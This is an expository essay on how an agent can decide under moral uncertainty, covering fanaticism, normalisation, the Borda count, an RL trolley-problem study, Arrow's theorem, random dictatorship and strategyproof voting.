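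A common scale creates a problem that philosophers call fanaticism. A theory in which the agent has very little confidence can decide the outcome if it assigns high enough stakes. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the firefighting robot, this time in a block of flats. The right room contains a collapsed person. The left room has four listed residents, and there is an even chance that they have already escaped. The robot has 99% confidence in a utilitarian theory that scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and 1% in a theory of strict duties that scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted sums are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, even though the utilitarian theory favours the left.

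A theory can dominate the weighted total at any level of confidence above zero. If the agent has confidence ε in a theory that scores one option *g* points above another, the theory adds ε*g* to the difference between them, and a large enough *g* will outweigh everything else. Infinite stakes are worse because they can leave the total undefined, as when the agent has some confidence in a theory that makes an act infinitely wrong and some in a theory that makes it infinitely right.

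Some philosophers would give such theories zero confidence. MacAskill and colleagues object that this means being certain that no evidence could ever support them. Their main reply is that the problem isn't specific to ethics, because a small chance of an infinitely good heaven causes the same trouble for ordinary expected utility. This is true, but the agent still has no way to choose.

They have a more practical reply for a theory that forbids lying absolutely. Suppose Doug could save ten lives by telling a lie. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness seems to forbid the lie, because under absolutism lying is infinitely worse than letting people die. But this assumes that a life has the same value under absolutism as under utilitarianism. Instead, a lie might be equally bad under both theories, with lives having almost no value by comparison under absolutism. If Doug's confidence in this second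 way of matching the theories is even about a hundredth of his confidence in absolutism, he should lie.

Szabo and colleagues prefer to change the averaging method. A trimmed mean ignores the lowest and highest scores for each option, up to a set share of the agent's confidence at each end. With 10% trimming, the robot ignores the theory of strict duties and goes left. This protects it only from extreme theories with a combined confidence of up to 10%. Choosing the option with the highest median score gives complete protection, but any theory with more than half the confidence then determines every choice, whatever is at stake for the others. In the running example, A's median is 100 and C's is 80, so the agent does what P1 wants instead of choosing the compromise.

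The robot may not need protecting from fanaticism. If the scale is right, going left almost certainly gains one point but carries a 1% chance of losing 9,000. People accept much less favourable odds when they insure their houses. The objection to fanaticism is strongest when there is reason to doubt the scale.

### Giving every candidate equal say

If no common scale exists, the agent can create one by normalisation, which rescales the candidates' utilities so that candidates held with equal confidence have equal influence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed equalising their ranges, so that every candidate's worst option scores 0 and its best scores 100. This undoes the tenfold change to P2, so C again scores highest.

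However, equal ranges favour theories that place nearly everything at one extreme or the other. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that a murderer comes to Sophie's door and she can save her family by lying. She is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism on which the worst possible act is forcing ten billion people into lives of agony, and 1% confident in an absolutist theory on which every lie is maximally wrong. If she equalises the ranges over all conceivable acts, a lie under absolutism is as bad as ten billion lives of agony under utilitarianism. Sophie would then have to tell the murderer the truth even if her confidence in absolutism were one in a hundred million.

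MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise variance, the average squared distance of a candidate's scores from their mean. If μ<sub>i</sub> is candidate *i*'s mean score and σ<sub>i</sub> is the square root of its variance, the agent chooses the option with the highest value of

$$\sum_i c_i \, \frac{u_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Absolutism's scores are nearly all at the extremes, so they have a high variance for their range, and this rescaling shrinks them. A geometric argument also supports using variance. Each candidate can be represented as a point on a graph with one axis for each option. A candidate that is indifferent between all the options has no influence, and it lies on the line where all the coordinates are equal. A candidate's distance from this line is proportional to σ<sub>i</sub>, so giving the candidates equal variance puts them all at the same distance from having no influence.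 Variance can also work for theories that have no best or worst option and therefore no range.

The agent still has to decide which options to include in the calculation. Including every conceivable option is unworkable, so MacAskill and colleagues tentatively recommend using only the options on the current menu. But then the scale changes with the menu, and no fixed utility function describes the agent's choices. When the menu has two options, both range and variance normalisation make the gap between them the same size for every candidate that isn't indifferent. The agent then picks the option favoured by the candidates in which it has more total confidence, even if the choice is trivial according to those candidates and grave according to the others.

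### When a candidate only ranks the options

Some moral theories may be merely ordinal, as MacAskill (2014) calls them in *Normative Uncertainty*. They rank options without meaningful gaps between them, so there is nothing to rescale. For such theories, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda count, which scores an option under each theory as the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The agent multiplies each score by its confidence in that theory and adds up the results.

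In the running example, P1 gives A 2 points, C 0 and B −2, and P2 gives B 2, C 0 and A −2. The weighted totals are 0.4 for A, 0 for C and −0.4 for B, so A wins. The count doesn't reflect that both candidates rate C at 80, and the result would be the same if they both rated it at 1. Suppose we add an option D, a slightly worse version of C that neither candidate would choose. C now wins with a score of 1 to A's 0.6, because D comes between C and each candidate's last choice.

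Dividing one option into two can also change which option wins. Sophie can stop a runaway train from killing five people by flipping a switch, which diverts it towards one person, or by pushing a large man into its path. With her confidence spread over three theories, flipping the switch scores 0.5 and doing nothing scores 0.4. If the switch can be flipped to the left or to the right, and she counts these as two options, doing nothing rises to 0.6 and wins. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a size and dividing the original option's size between its two versions, so that together they count for as much as it did. The same fix works for variance, but it requires the agent to judge how large its options are.

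They still prefer the Borda count to methods that always choose an option that would win a majority against each of the others. Under any such method, greater confidence in a theory can change the choice to an option that the theory ranks lower, which never happens with the Borda count. Voters can easily manipulate a Borda count by misreporting their rankings, which is a serious problem for a club but not for moral theories, since they can't misreport anything.

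### Trolley problems on a grid

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) tests several of these ideas on a program that learns by trial and error. The program moves around a small grid while a runaway trolley heads for *X* people. It can divert the trolley by standing on a switch, and in some versions it can push a large man onto the track. Its confidence is split between a utilitarian theory that counts everyone harmed and a deontological theory that counts only the harm the program itself causes.

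| Problem | Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Switch, hitting one person | −1 | −1 |
| Classic | Do nothing | −*X* | 0 |
| Double | Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Double | Switch, hitting two people | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Do nothing | −*X* | 0 |
| Doomsday | The classic actions, plus "doomsday" | −300 for doomsday | −10 for doomsday |

A plain weighted sum has the scale problem. With five people on the track, it favours pulling the switch when confidence in utilitarianism is above 20%, but multiplying deontology's numbers by ten raises that threshold to 71%.

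Ecoffet and Lehman then compared two methods that need no common scale. In Nash voting, each theory has a neural network with a limited budget of votes, which it casts for or against each action. The program takes the action with the highest confidence-weighted vote, and each network learns to vote in the way that is best for its own theory. The method is named after Nash equilibrium, in which no voter could do better by changing only its own votes, and is different from Nash bargaining. Variance voting sets the votes directly from each theory's scores, after equalising the variance of the scores across theories.

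In the classic trolley problem, Nash voting was not sensitive to the stakes. The theory held with more confidence won whether the trolley was heading for two people or ten, because both networks used all their votes on their preferred action. Nash voting became somewhat sensitive to the stakes when the program faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing the stakes of the second, since the networks then had a reason to save votes when little was at stake in the first. Variance voting was sensitive to the stakes even with a single problem, because Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all the situations the program may meet, which gives a theory more influence when its stakes are higher than usual.

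In the double problem, the switch is a compromise option. Utilitarianism favors pushing the man and deontology favors doing nothing, but the switch isn't very bad under either theory. Nash voting never chose the switch, apart from minor errors, while variance voting did when confidence in the two theories was fairly close. Nash voting sometimes chose it if the networks had trained without information about which theory they were competing against, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the reason it otherwise didn't.

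Another version shows that the program can abandon a plan partway through. A guard protects the large man, so the program has to lie to the guard before it can push him. If the program learns each theory's scores on the assumption that the theory will control every later step, utilitarianism votes strongly for the lie. Deontology then often wins the next vote, so the program doesn't push the man and has lied for nothing. Doing nothing would have been better according to deontology and no worse according to utilitarianism. Learning the scores from the actions the program will actually take almost eliminates this problem.

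Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a sequence of choices in which variance voting never settles on a first move. Each of the two moves leads to a situation where more is at stake for the theory that favoured it. This raises that theory's variance and weakens its vote on the first move, so the program switches to the other move, and the same thing then happens to the other theory. The only stable solution is to take each move half the time.

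The doomsday action, which harms a great many people, reveals a more serious flaw. Neither theory would ever choose it, and adding it to the classic problem did not affect Nash voting, but it made variance voting do nothing in many cases where it had previously used the switch. If the problem is treated as a single choice with five people on the track, the switch wins without the doomsday action when confidence in utilitarianism is above 50%. With the doomsday action, utilitarianism's scores run from −1 to −300, so rescaling almost eliminates the difference between hitting one person and hitting five, and the threshold rises to about 89%.

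Ecoffet and Lehman ran each experiment only once, and Nash voting was often unstable, so the exact boundaries between actions are less reliable than the broad patterns. The doomsday effect, however, follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on the training. Deleting any option that every theory rejects would solve this case, but adding a third theory that favoured doomsday would bring the option back, even if that theory were held with very little confidence. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that, because of Arrow's theorem, any complete solution would create other problems.

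## Arrow's theorem and whether a lottery escapes it

An agent without a common scale can still work from its candidates' rankings. One simple way is to compare the options two at a time, and rank one above the other if the candidates that prefer it hold more than half of the agent's confidence. The Marquis de Condorcet found in 1785 that majorities of this kind can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose an agent has equal confidence in three candidates:

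- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

The agent has two thirds of its confidence in rankings that place A above B, two thirds in rankings that place B above C, and two thirds in rankings that place C above A. This is a Condorcet cycle, so whichever option the agent picks, a two-thirds majority favours another. If the agent compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the order of the comparisons decides the result. Starting with A and B leads to C, starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B. These three rankings produce a cycle whenever each has less than half the confidence, even if the shares are unequal.

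### Arrow's five conditions

Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student in economics, asked whether any other procedure could do better. His procedures take one ranking, possibly with ties, from each of a fixed list of people and return a single overall ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions, given here with candidate preferences in place of people:

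- Unrestricted domain: the procedure gives a result for every combination of rankings the candidates could have.
- Ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking.
- Pareto: if every candidate strictly prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
- Independence: the overall ranking of two options depends only on how each candidate ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no candidate whose strict preferences the overall ranking always follows, whatever the other candidates prefer.

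Arrow proved in 1951 that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. The theorem also covers procedures that weight candidates by confidence, because none of the conditions requires candidates to be treated equally.

Weighted majorities fail the ordering condition, and the Borda count fails independence. In the running example, the Borda count gives A 0.4 and B −0.4. If C moved from second place to last in P1, B would rise to 0.8 and overtake A, even though neither candidate's ranking of A against B would have changed. Always following the most likely candidate meets every condition except non-dictatorship.

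### Why the conditions conflict

A standard proof shows that the other conditions give all the power to one candidate. A group of candidates is decisive if the overall ranking puts one option above another whenever every member of the group does, whatever the other candidates prefer. The Pareto condition makes the group of all candidates decisive.

The proof first shows that if a group gets its way on one pair of options when everyone else disagrees, it is decisive on every pair. Suppose a group can put A above B when all the others prefer B. Let the group rank A over B over C, and let the others rank B above both A and C. The overall ranking puts A above B because the group gets its way, and B above C because everyone agrees on that. By transitivity, A is above C. The others could have ranked A and C either way, so by independence the group's preference alone settles that pair. Similar steps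 cover all the other pairs.

The proof then splits a decisive group in two and uses Condorcet's rankings. The first part ranks A over B over C, the second ranks B over C over A, and any candidates outside the group rank C over A over B. Both parts rank B over C, so B is above C overall. If A is also above C overall, the result agrees with the first part where all other candidates disagree, so the first part is decisive. If A is not above C, then B is above A, and the second part is decisive for the same reason. Either way, a smaller group is decisive, and repeating the split eventually leaves one candidate, which is a dictator.

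### Candidates in place of voters

The ordering condition is more compelling for one agent than for a society. The economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow had no reason to expect a society to be as consistent as a person. That objection doesn't apply to a single agent, and circular preferences expose it to the money pump. Requiring strict preference to be transitive, but not indifference, wouldn't help much. Allan Gibbard showed that this leads to an oligarchy, a group of candidates that determines the outcome when it is unanimous and whose members can each veto any strict preference they oppose. An agent torn between several moral theories would then often have no preference.

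The Pareto condition also carries over well. If every candidate prefers A to B, an agent that chooses B needs a reason not found in any of its candidates. Szabo and Modgil's robot had such a reason, but it came from using different weights for different rooms.

Unrestricted domain is easier to dispute. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a moral criterion, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a procedure for weighing moral reasons needn't handle rankings that could never arise. Her argument doesn't apply to a doctor guessing at a patient's wishes, since the patient might have wanted almost anything. Even for moral theories, it doesn't fully avoid the problem, because some versions of the theorem use a single set of rankings and replace independence with neutrality, which requires the procedure to treat two pairs of options alike if the candidates' preferences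 over them have the same pattern. A procedure that receives only rankings and weights has no obvious basis for treating such pairs differently.

Sometimes the rankings are similar enough to avoid the conflict. Suppose an agent's moral theories differ on how much of its income to give away, and each theory ranks an amount lower the further it is from the theory's ideal. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that in cases like this, ties aside, majority voting produces a ranking with the median ideal at the top. If the agent has 40% confidence in giving 1%, 25% in giving 10% and 35% in giving 50%, it gives 10%.

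Non-dictatorship is mainly a demand for fairness between people. A club that always followed one member's preferences would be unfair to the others, but an agent that is 95% confident in one moral theory is not being unfair to the other theories by always following it. Arrow's definition can also count a voter with no special power as a dictator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. Zelig is always in the majority, so he is a dictator in Arrow's sense. Likewise, if two of an agent's three equally likely theories always agree, both are dictators under majority rule.

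Independence is the easiest condition for an agent to give up. The political scientist Iain McLean defends it for elections because voters can manipulate procedures that violate it, but moral theories don't vote tactically. Maskin, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, calls the condition unjustifiably strict because it prevents a procedure from responding to how strongly people prefer one option to another. A candidate that ranks ten options between A and B probably assigns a bigger difference in value to them than one that ranks them side by side. The Borda count uses that evidence, which independence forbids.

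### Two conditions called independence

Ecoffet and Lehman state independence differently from Arrow. In their version, if an agent chooses A when B is also available, adding another option shouldn't make it choose B. The rankings stay the same here, whereas Arrow's condition concerns changes in the rankings of a fixed set of options.

A procedure can meet either condition without meeting the other. Suppose an agent uses the Borda count once to rank every conceivable option and then always takes the highest-ranked option on its menu. Adding an option to the menu can never make the agent switch from one old option to another, so the procedure meets the menu condition. But its ranking of A and B depends on where the candidates rank C, so it violates Arrow's condition.

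Majority comparisons meet Arrow's condition but can violate the menu condition. In Condorcet's case, an agent following majorities chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it chooses A when all three are available, then adding B to a menu of A and C changes its choice from C to A. Choosing B or C from the full menu causes a similar reversal.

Arrow may have confused the two conditions. He defended his own with the case of a candidate who dies after the poll, arguing that the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on anyone's opinion of the dead candidate. But in that case the menu changes, while the voters' preferences presumably stay the same. The conditions are still connected, because if a procedure always picks one option and uses only the voters' preferences over the options on the menu, the menu condition forces it to follow a ranking that also meets Arrow's condition. So a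 deterministic voting system of this kind cannot meet both the Pareto and menu conditions without a dictator, as Ecoffet and Lehman say.

### What a lottery changes

Adding lotteries to the options does not by itself remove the conflict. According to Brandl and Brandt's *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), Kalai and Schmeidler proved a version of Arrow's theorem in 1977 for candidates with von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences over lotteries, provided there are at least four basic options. An agent that wants one fixed ranking of lotteries therefore still faces the conflict. Brandl and Brandt avoid it by allowing preferences over lotteries to be intransitive. Only one procedure that treats all candidates equally then meets the Pareto and independence conditions, and its top choices are the maximal lotteries, which no other lottery beats in a majority comparison.

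The procedure can also be random, returning a probability distribution over rankings instead of a single ranking. The sampling rule does this by drawing a candidate and adopting its ranking. If the candidates have no ties, the rule meets a natural version of each of Arrow's conditions. It works for any combination of rankings, and each draw yields a complete and transitive ranking. If every candidate ranks A above B, the result always does too. The chance that A ends up above B is the total confidence in the candidates that rank A above B, so it depends only on how the candidates rank those two options. No candidate with less than full confidence always determines the result.

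In Condorcet's case, the sampling rule chooses each option a third of the time. Every draw has a dictator, but chance determines which one, not the procedure. The rule also satisfies regularity, a random version of the menu condition, under which adding an option never raises the chance of choosing an existing one. In *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament*, Sprumont (2025) sees this as a way for a group to reconcile fairness with rationality. However, an agent that makes a new draw for each comparison can still make cyclic choices.

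### Why power adds up

Other random procedures might do the same without putting one candidate in charge of each draw. Barberà and Sonnenschein studied these procedures in 1978. *Random aggregation without the Pareto principle* (Picot, 2012) describes their result. With at least three options, the Pareto and independence conditions give every group of candidates a number measuring its power to impose a shared preference on any pair of options. In Arrow's theorem, this number is 0 or 1. Under the sampling rule, it is the group's total confidence, so the power of two separate groups adds up.

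When there are few options, a group's power need not equal the sum of its members' powers. Suppose an agent has three candidates and uses a coin rule, under which the overall ranking follows the candidates on any pair of options where all three agree, and otherwise each option has an even chance of being above the other. One candidate alone then has power 1/2, and so do two together, which is impossible under any confidence distribution.

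The coin rule is only possible if some distribution over complete rankings gives the right chance for every pair. Sprumont cites a test for this, due to Dridi. With up to five options, a suitable distribution exists if, for any three of them, the chances of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to between 1 and 2. The coin rule always passes. But the test is no longer sufficient with six options, and this example shows the coin rule failing:

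| Candidate | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | Y2, Y3, X1, Y1, X2, X3 |
| 2 | Y1, Y3, X2, Y2, X1, X3 |
| 3 | Y1, Y2, X3, Y3, X1, X2 |

Each candidate ranks one X above the Y with the same number, and all three prefer every Y to the Xs with different numbers. The overall ranking must respect those unanimous preferences, so it can put at most one X above its own Y. If it put both X1 above Y1 and X2 above Y2, it would form a cycle, because it must also put Y1 above X2 and Y2 above X1. The probabilities of the three Xs ranking above their own Ys therefore can't total more than 1, but the coin rule requires a total of 1.5.

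The same example works if each row stands for a group of candidates, so the powers of three groups that together include every candidate can't total more than 1. They can't total less than 1 either. A ranking that puts A above C must put A above B or B above C, and applying this to suitable preferences shows that two groups combined never have more than the sum of their separate powers. With six or more options, power is therefore additive. McLennan proved this in 1980, and Sprumont summarises the result as saying that independence and unanimity essentially characterise random dictatorship.

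Peleg and Pattanaik (1986), in *Distribution of Power under Stochastic Social Choice Rules*, reached a similar result for choices from menus. They showed that weighted random dictatorship is almost the only procedure that never chooses an option everyone ranks below another available one, has choice probabilities that depend only on preferences over the menu, and satisfies regularity. Nandeibam (1994), in *Note On Randomized Social Choice And Random Dictatorships*, notes that Peleg and Pattanaik require at least two more options than individuals.

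If the sampling rule holds on every smaller menu, the extra options help show that it also holds on the full one. When at least two options are nobody's favourite, removing any one of them leaves each favourite with its usual share and the rest with no chance. By regularity, no option can have a higher chance on the full menu than on a smaller one, so the options that are nobody's favourite still have no chance. The chances must add up to one, so each favourite keeps its usual share.

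The running example has two candidates and three options, which is one option too few for the theorem to apply. If the agent follows the sampling rule on every pair, it chooses C over A 40% of the time and C over B 60% of the time. Under regularity, it can therefore choose C from the full menu up to 40% of the time. If a fourth option is added, even one that neither candidate likes, the theorem applies and the probability of choosing C from the full menu must be zero. Nandeibam found that three options are enough if the independence condition is replaced with strategyproofness, which means that no one can gain by misreporting a preference.

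Requiring stricter consistency brings back an ordinary dictator. Luce's choice axiom requires the odds between two options to be the same on every menu, as they are in softmax choice. Suppose P1, with 60% of the confidence, ranks A over C over B, and P2 ranks B over A over C. The sampling rule gives odds of 60 to 40 for A against B and 40 to 60 for B against C. By Luce's axiom, A and C should then be equally likely, but both candidates rank A above C. The same contradiction arises whenever power is split, so one candidate must have all of it. Pattanaik and Barrett, in *The Choice Axiom of Luce and Stochastic Social Decisions*, study the axiom in a more general setting, where individuals' choices may also be random.

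### Weaker conditions and other lotteries

Sewell, MacKay and McLean argued in 2009 that weaker axioms allow random procedures other than random dictatorship. MacIver (2011), in *Maximum entropy methods for single-winner elections?*, outlines a method of this kind. For every pair of options, it keeps the sampling rule's probability of ranking one above the other. Among all the distributions over rankings with those probabilities, it picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. At least one distribution with those probabilities always exists, because the sampling rule produces one.

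In the running example, the sampling rule ranks A above B, A above C, and C above B, each with probability 60%. The most evenly spread distribution over rankings that matches those figures puts A first 44% of the time, C 31% and B 24%. This gives the compromise option a real chance. But like the sampling rule, the method doesn't account for how strong the candidates' preferences are. It is also hard to compute because the number of rankings grows very quickly with the number of options, and ten options can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways.

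The method has to give up some property of random dictatorship, because pairwise figures don't contain enough information to determine choices from larger menus. Sprumont compares a population split equally between A over B over C and its reverse with one split equally between A over C over B and its reverse. Every pair is tied in both populations, but when all three options are available, random dictatorship never chooses B in the first or C in the second. A method that uses only the pairwise figures must treat the two populations alike. Sprumont proves that, in general, such a method cannot both satisfy regularity and base its choice from each menu only on the comparisons within that menu.

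Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, also arrive at random dictatorship, by applying a Pareto condition to choice probabilities instead of preferences. If everyone would choose A more often than B, society must too, and the same goes for some more complex statements about probabilities. They prove that society then acts on a weighted average of its members' random utilities. If each member has one fixed utility function, this amounts to drawing a member at random and choosing as that member would.

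Harsanyi's unanimity condition concerns preferences over lotteries, and it allows society to choose C in the running example. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey's condition concerns choices, and it rules out C because neither candidate would choose it from the full menu. In return, their version of utilitarianism doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel.

A lottery escapes Arrow's theorem as he stated it, because his condition forbids a permanent dictator and the sampling rule has none. But if there are enough options and the independence condition holds, a lottery can only divide the chance of being dictator among the members. This may be a good solution for a club, since the complaint against a dictator is that the same member always decides. It is less useful to an agent looking for a compromise, because after every draw one candidate preference decides everything.

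### Comparing strengths instead

The other way out is to use more information than rankings contain. Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that cardinal utilities avoid the impossibility only if they are also comparable between people. With a common scale, the confidence-weighted sum meets all five conditions, if independence means that the overall ranking of two options depends only on the candidates' utilities for those two.

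Normalisation does not fully replace a common scale, because rescaling by range or variance makes the comparison of two options depend on which other options are available. In Ecoffet and Lehman's example of variance voting, the doomsday action affects how the other actions compare.

However, avoiding Arrow's impossibility may not require a full numerical scale. Balinski and Laraki showed in 2007 that shared grades, such as "good", "acceptable" and "terrible", can be enough. One simple method ranks options by their median grade. An agent's moral theories might share such grades even if they have no common unit, but "acceptable" would have to mean roughly the same thing in each theory. If the theories' thresholds for each grade could differ widely, the grades would carry no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem would apply.

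## Why sampling is hard to manipulate, and what that costs

Suppose P1 and P2 are the preferences of two club members, Ann and Ben, who hold 60% and 40% of the weight. If both report their ratings honestly, a weighted combination chooses C, which Ann rates at 80. If Ann instead reports a rating of 0 for C, its score falls from 80 to 32, and A, which she rates at 100, wins with 60. Any reported rating below about 47 has the same effect. Ben gets an option he rates at 0 instead of one he rates at 80. He can't prevent this, because even if he reports 100 for C, its score only rises to 40.

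Under the sampling rule, the same lie gains Ann nothing, because the rule uses only each member's favourite. If she named C as her favourite, she would get C 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, which is worth 48 to her, while honesty is worth 60. No misreport can do better than honesty, so the rule is strategyproof.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

People can also gain by lying under procedures that use only rankings. In the running example, A wins under the Borda count, but if Ben falsely ranks C above B, C's score rises from 0 to 0.8, above A's 0.4, and he gets an option worth 80 to him instead of one worth 0. This lie also raises the weighted total from 60 to 80, so manipulation isn't always harmful. But Ann can respond by ranking C last, and then A wins again.

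Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that almost every procedure has this problem. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states the theorem for procedures that choose a single option from people's rankings without using chance. At least one of three things is true of any such procedure:

- Someone can manipulate it in some situation.
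- One person is a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the possible results.
- It has at most two possible results.

With only two possible outcomes, majority voting is strategyproof, since a vote against the option you prefer can only hurt you. With three or more, only a dictatorship is strategyproof, which is much the same conclusion as Arrow's theorem. Unequal weights don't help, because this limit also applies to procedures that treat people unequally.

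Some computer scientists hoped to find voting rules that people could manipulate in theory but not in practice, because working out a successful lie would take too much computation. *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?* (Procaccia, 2010) reports that later work indicated that the prominent rules are usually easy to manipulate.

### Gibbard's theorem about lotteries

The 1973 theorem doesn't cover procedures that can end in a tie. Gibbard argued that one can't tell whether such a procedure is manipulable without knowing how it breaks ties, and that if it breaks them by chance, its results are lotteries. In his 1977 paper he therefore studied procedures that turn rankings into lotteries. A person manipulates one of these by submitting a dishonest ranking that produces a lottery with higher expected utility than their honest ranking would have.

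Random dictatorship is one strategyproof procedure of this kind. Another is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. In the running example, A beats both B and C, and C beats B, so A has a 2/3 chance of winning and C has a 1/3 chance. A third procedure is to draw a person at random and toss a coin between their top two options, which gives C a 1/2 chance.

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof procedure is a random mixture of rules that a single person controls and rules that can only choose between two fixed options. In his proof, he considers the smallest possible lie, swapping two neighbouring options in a ranking. If the procedure is strategyproof, the swap can only move probability between those two options, and only towards the one that moved up. Suppose that swapping someone's fourth and fifth options raised the total chance of their top three. A person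 who valued the top three almost equally, and the rest hardly at all, would gain by making the swap dishonestly. If the swap lowered that chance, a similar person who really ranked the two options the other way round would gain by swapping them back.

When a person swaps two options in their ranking, the amount of probability that moves between them can't depend on where other people rank any third option. This is because at least one of the two options keeps the same probability when someone else swaps a different pair. The amount therefore splits into a part that depends only on the person's own ranking and a part that depends only on who prefers which of the two options. Adding up the first parts gives rules that one person controls, and adding up the second parts gives rules confined to two options.

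Most of these mixtures can pick an option that everyone ranks below another. For example, if everyone agrees that A is best, drawing two options at random may still leave a choice between B and C. Ex post efficiency requires that this never happen, whatever the draw. With at least three options, it eliminates every rule that can only pick from a fixed pair, since everyone might prefer a third. It also eliminates the coin toss between one person's top two, because everyone else might share that person's ranking. Only random dictatorship remains, with odds that don't depend on what anyone reports. Gibbard credits this corollary to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein.

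Ex ante efficiency is a stricter condition that applies to the lottery before the draw and requires that no other lottery would be better for everyone. Gibbard showed that a strategyproof procedure can meet this condition only if one fixed person is the dictator. Random dictatorship fails it in the running example. Its lottery is worth 60 to Ann and 40 to Ben, and both would prefer C for certain.

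Gibbard thought all these mixtures were "grossly defective" ways for a community to decide. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2023) are less critical in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*. They point out that a draw with equal odds is very fair, unlike a fixed dictatorship, and that people use such draws to allocate private goods.

They also show that tolerating a little inefficiency doesn't help much. Suppose a procedure chooses among *m* options and may pick each option that everyone ranks below some other option with probability up to (1 − ε)/*m*. If the procedure is strategyproof, it must be a random dictatorship with probability at least ε. With four options and a limit of 5%, for example, it is a random dictatorship at least 80% of the time.

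Strategyproof procedures are also limited in how closely they can follow a majority. Brandt and colleagues prove that if one of *m* options would beat each of the others in a majority vote, no strategyproof procedure can guarantee it a chance above 2/*m*. Drawing two options at random and voting between them reaches that limit, as it did for A in the running example. Procaccia finds similar limits for other voting rules. If each voter gives an option one Borda point for every option they rank below it, choosing an option completely at random guarantees half the best possible score on average. When there are many options, no strategyproof procedure can guarantee much more.

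### Asking for strengths as well as rankings

Gibbard's procedures use only rankings. Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished paper of 1980 that also asking people how strongly they prefer each option doesn't help. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof. In this setting, each person reports a utility function with a single favourite, scaled so that the best option is worth 1 and the worst 0. If there are at least three options, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof procedure that is also unanimous, meaning that it always chooses everyone's favourite when they all share one. Normalising ranges therefore can't make a weighted combination strategyproof.

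The proof begins with two people, Ann and Ben. Suppose Ben rates his own favourite at 1 and Ann's at 0.99. He could get Ann's favourite for certain by naming it as his own, so his honest report must get him a lottery worth at least 0.99 to him. As the gap between the two ratings shrinks to zero, all the probability must go to the two favourites. Dutta and colleagues show that each person's favourite gets a fixed share of it, whichever options the two favourites are.

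Suppose the proportions are 60% for Ann's favourite and 40% for Ben's. Whenever Ann's favourite is A and Ben's is B, the chance of a result other than B can't exceed 60%. If it did, someone in Ann's place who disliked only B would gain by reporting Ann's ratings. For the same reason, the chance of a result other than A can't exceed 40%. A third option can't have any chance of being chosen, because it would count towards both figures and make them add up to more than 100%.

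This argument assumes that ratings can be arbitrarily close together. If people can distinguish only fixed steps of utility, the theorem fails. Dutta and colleagues give an example with two people, three options and steps of size η. When both people rank the same option second and rate it at least 0.5, a procedure can choose that option with probability up to η/(1 + η) and still be strategyproof. With steps of a quarter, that is 20%. This probability approaches zero as the steps get finer, and any strategyproof and unanimous procedures that converge must converge to random dictatorship.

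### Ties

Gibbard's ballots don't allow ties, and Dutta and colleagues assume that everyone has a single favourite. Random serial dictatorship breaks ties by drawing again, and it is still strategyproof and ex post efficient.

But it can produce a lottery that is worse for everyone than another available one. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, give an example with four equally weighted people:

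| Person | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A and C tied, then B, then D |
| 2 | B and D tied, then A, then C |
| 3 | A, D, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A, D |

The result is C if person 1 is drawn first and person 4 second, and D if person 2 is drawn first and person 3 second. Overall, A and B have a 5/12 chance each, and C and D have 1/12 each. All four people would prefer a fair coin toss between A and B, for any utilities consistent with their rankings.

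Without ties, random dictatorship never does this badly. Another lottery may be better for everyone given their particular utilities, as C is for Ann and Ben, but no lottery is better for everyone on every set of utilities that fits the rankings. Brandl and colleagues prove that, with at least four people and four options, any extension to ties that treats all people alike and all options alike must either sometimes choose a lottery when another is better for everyone in this sense, or sometimes let a person gain by lying about their ranking. This is true even if we count only lies that would benefit the liar on every utility function that fits their ranking.

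### Limits on what people might prefer

The theorems assume that people could have almost any preferences. When moral theories differ only on how much income to give away, as in the earlier case, choosing the median ideal is also strategyproof. If the median is 10%, reporting 90% for a theory whose ideal is 50% doesn't raise the median. The median is often a moderate option.

This solution can fail when there is more than one quantity to choose. Dutta, Peters and Sen cite their own earlier proof that random dictatorship is again the only strategyproof and unanimous procedure if the options fill a region of two or more dimensions and people can have any smooth preferences that have a single peak and favour mixtures. An agent that must decide both how much to give and how to divide it between causes may face this problem.

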